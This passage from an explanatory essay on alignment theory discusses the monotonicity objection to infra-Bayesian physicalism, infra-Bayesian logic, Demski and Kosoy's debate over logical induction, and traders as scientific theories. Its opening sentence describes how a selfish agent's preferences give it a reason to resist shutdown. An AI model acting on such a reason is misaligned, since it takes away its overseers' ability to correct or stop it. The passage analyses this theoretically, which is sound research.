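Death is then the worst possible outcome for a selfish agent, which gives it a reason to resist being shut down, as Kosoy and Appel note. For an agent that cares about the world, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything. Creating another, disconnected world can never do harm by this standard, however miserable its inhabitants, though most people can imagine a world that would be worse than nothing.

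Kosoy and Appel offer four replies, roughly in order of how plausible they find them:

- Perfect physicalists must obey the principle, but humans aren't perfect physicalists. Describing human preferences would then require a further theory, about agents that think of themselves as separate from the physical world they live in.
- Something is wrong with the mathematics. One cheap repair discards the possibility of extra computations, but then a more detailed description of the world no longer refines a coarser one, and they expect this to interfere with learning.
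- Nobody can be certain what follows death, so someone who seems to prefer death to suffering may be giving some weight to an afterlife.
- The principle is correct, and we should accept its odd consequences.

The third reply seems the weakest. A person who would rather die than be tortured need not expect anything after death, and the reply works even less well for someone who would rather a miserable world had never existed. A commenter suggested instead that evolution gave humans such a strong aversion to certain kinds of suffering that, as a side effect, nonexistence can look better. This may explain where the preference came from, but it doesn't show that the preference is mistaken.

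Kosoy and Appel also argue that an AI with monotonic preferences might do little damage in practice. It would choose wrongly between destruction and something worse, but they think that if those are the only options, something has already gone terribly wrong. It might also satisfy several users by making a separate world for each, and one user's world might contain atrocities against another. These cases are rare, but the possible harm is so large that their rarity is not very reassuring.

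In a later review of the work, Kosoy still considered monotonicity the strongest objection and said that every solution she knew required accepting something strange. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) calls the monotonicity requirement the biggest limitation of the earlier version and presents new definitions that remove it, so the objection applies only to the original definitions. The rest of the theory is also unsettled. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* describes the framework as "still somewhat tentative".

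### A logic for partial hypotheses

A set of distributions over all programs and all physical states is far too large to write out, so researchers have looked for an infra-Bayesian logic, a language for building complicated hypotheses from simple ones.

Some parts are easy to define, such as "and" and "or". To join two hypotheses with "and", we keep the distributions that satisfy both. To join them with "or", we combine the two sets and add all weighted averages of their members, which makes the result convex. In ordinary logic, "A and (B or C)" is equivalent to "(A and B) or (A and C)", but this can fail here. Suppose A is the hypothesis that a coin's chance of heads is 0.5, B that it is 0.2, and C that it is 0.8. "B or C" allows every chance from 0.2 to 0.8, so "A and (B or C)" allows a fair coin. "(A and B) or (A and C)" allows nothing, because A contradicts both B and C.

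Researchers have tried to develop a full logic that meets a list of technical conditions, but they reported that none of their candidates met them all. For now, a designer has to specify a hypothesis class in some other way, such as with the systems of linear equations in Kosoy's work on bandits.

### Changing one's mind by thinking

Demski thinks infra-Bayesianism solves one half of a problem and logical induction helps with the other. Suppose an AI is trying to learn what a person values. It would be rash to assume that the person's values exactly match one of the AI's hypotheses, and infra-Bayesianism avoids this assumption by using partial hypotheses. But people's values also change as they think. Someone may sleep on a decision and wake up with a firmer view, without having learned anything they could name. An ordinary Bayesian or an infra-Bayesian changes its beliefs only in response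 to an observation. In logical induction, beliefs are market prices, which can also change when a trader finishes a calculation. Traders will still exploit price changes they can predict.

Kosoy replies that an infra-Bayesian agent with a computer can do the same. When it sees a program's output, it learns something about mathematics, which can change its beliefs about the world. Anyone who looked only at those beliefs would see no reason for the change. A partial hypothesis can even consist only of "trust whatever this program outputs", and the program could be a logical inductor.

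This answers the question of what the agent can represent, but Demski points out that consulting a program may take much more computation than doing the same reasoning directly. Kosoy agrees that an agent whose hypotheses were all black-box programs would learn slowly and need a lot of computation. She would mix such programs with hypotheses whose structure the agent can use.

They also disagree about what a theory of rational belief is for. Kosoy asks why it should matter that a trader could exploit an agent's beliefs if nobody in the agent's environment can make those trades. She thinks standards for beliefs should come from standards for action. Demski concedes that this is a weakness of logical induction, but values the criterion because many other desirable properties follow from it.

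Their test case is an agent that wants only for a button to be pressed on some day, no matter which. Every day it can leave the job for tomorrow, and if it always does, the button stays unpressed forever. Demski argues that an agent acting on a logical inductor's conditional probabilities would press it eventually:

1. Suppose the agent never presses the button.
2. Pressing it today would make success certain, so the agent must always think that waiting is at least as likely to succeed.
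3. Its probability that the button will be pressed later must therefore approach 1.
4. But if the button is in fact never pressed, nothing refutes "never", and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's probability for a sentence tends to zero only if the sentence can be refuted. This contradicts step 3.

Kosoy reasonably wants a rigorous theorem, because step 2 relies on the agent's estimate of what pressing would achieve. If the market gives pressing a very low probability, a tiny pricing error can make that estimate badly wrong, as it did for the agent that never took action A. She also doubts that goals about an unlimited future make sense. Demski answers that a theory of rationality shouldn't rule out a goal so easy to state.

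Demski suspects that a broader theory contains both frameworks and might describe a market with separate prices for buying and selling. Credal sets already suggest such prices. If a coin's chance of heads is somewhere between 0.30 and 0.45, a cautious agent would pay up to 0.30 for a ticket that pays 1 on heads and would sell one for no less than 0.45. A logical inductor buys and sells at a single price. Neither Demski nor Kosoy has worked out how the gap between the two prices should change as the agent thinks.

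### Traders as scientific theories

Some people see logical induction as a step towards a formal model of science. A Bayesian hypothesis has to predict everything, but a scientific theory doesn't. For example, the law of conservation of energy implies nothing about the half-life of tritium, and nobody counts this against it. The traders in logical induction can specialise in the same way, and so can partial hypotheses in infra-Bayesianism. Several traders can also be right at once, whereas Bayesian hypotheses compete for a total probability of 1. Supporters of the comparison with science still see four gaps in it.

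One issue is the treatment of old evidence. A trader earns money only from bets it makes after joining the market, so it gets no credit for explaining evidence that was already known. Solomonoff's predictor gives full credit for such explanations, and it penalises long hypotheses to guard against ones designed to fit the data. A hypothesis that has the last 20 coin flips written into it needs about 20 extra bits, and the penalty for those bits cancels its million-to-one advantage from fitting the flips. Scientists give some credit for explaining old evidence, but less than for a successful prediction.

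One explanation for giving old evidence less than full credit is that scientists are bad at judging how complex a theory is. If they could measure complexity exactly, they could give old evidence full credit. A rival explanation is that prediction is fundamental and simplicity is a guide to it. In 1977 the statistician Mervyn Stone showed that, with enough data, a standard penalty for extra parameters picks the same models as testing each model on data points left out when fitting it. Under either explanation, giving a new trader credit for the past would be awkward, because its bets would have changed the earlier prices, and the whole market might have to run again.

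Another gap is that a trader can profit without a theory of anything, as trader C did by exploiting inconsistent prices. Traders with insight into how the world works seem likely to make the largest profits eventually, but nobody has proved this.

Scientists also build new theories by repairing old ones, and a repaired theory keeps much of the old one's credibility. Logical induction takes its traders from a fixed list. They can adjust their bets based on experience, but a new trader inherits nothing from a successful one. Letting traders invest in each other would be one remedy, but it would make the market much harder to analyse.

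Finally, a trader's wealth doesn't reliably measure how close it is to the truth. If a successful trader split its money among 100 slightly different versions of itself, each would be about as accurate as the original but have a hundredth of the wealth. A trader can also get rich by betting against a popular mistake while being wrong about most other things. Even a theory that predicts perfectly might not be true, since astronomers in Ptolemy's tradition could improve their forecasts by adding circular motions that don't exist.

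Another objection is that wealth plays a smaller part in logical induction than the comparison assumes. The algorithm gives its traders fixed weights, in a largely arbitrary order, and every day it must compute the bets of every trader that has joined, however much that trader has lost. The auction that Oesterheld and colleagues use to choose actions is closer to the picture of science. In that auction, a hypothesis whose promises are met can afford to bid again, and the agent doesn't have to compute one that has run out of money.
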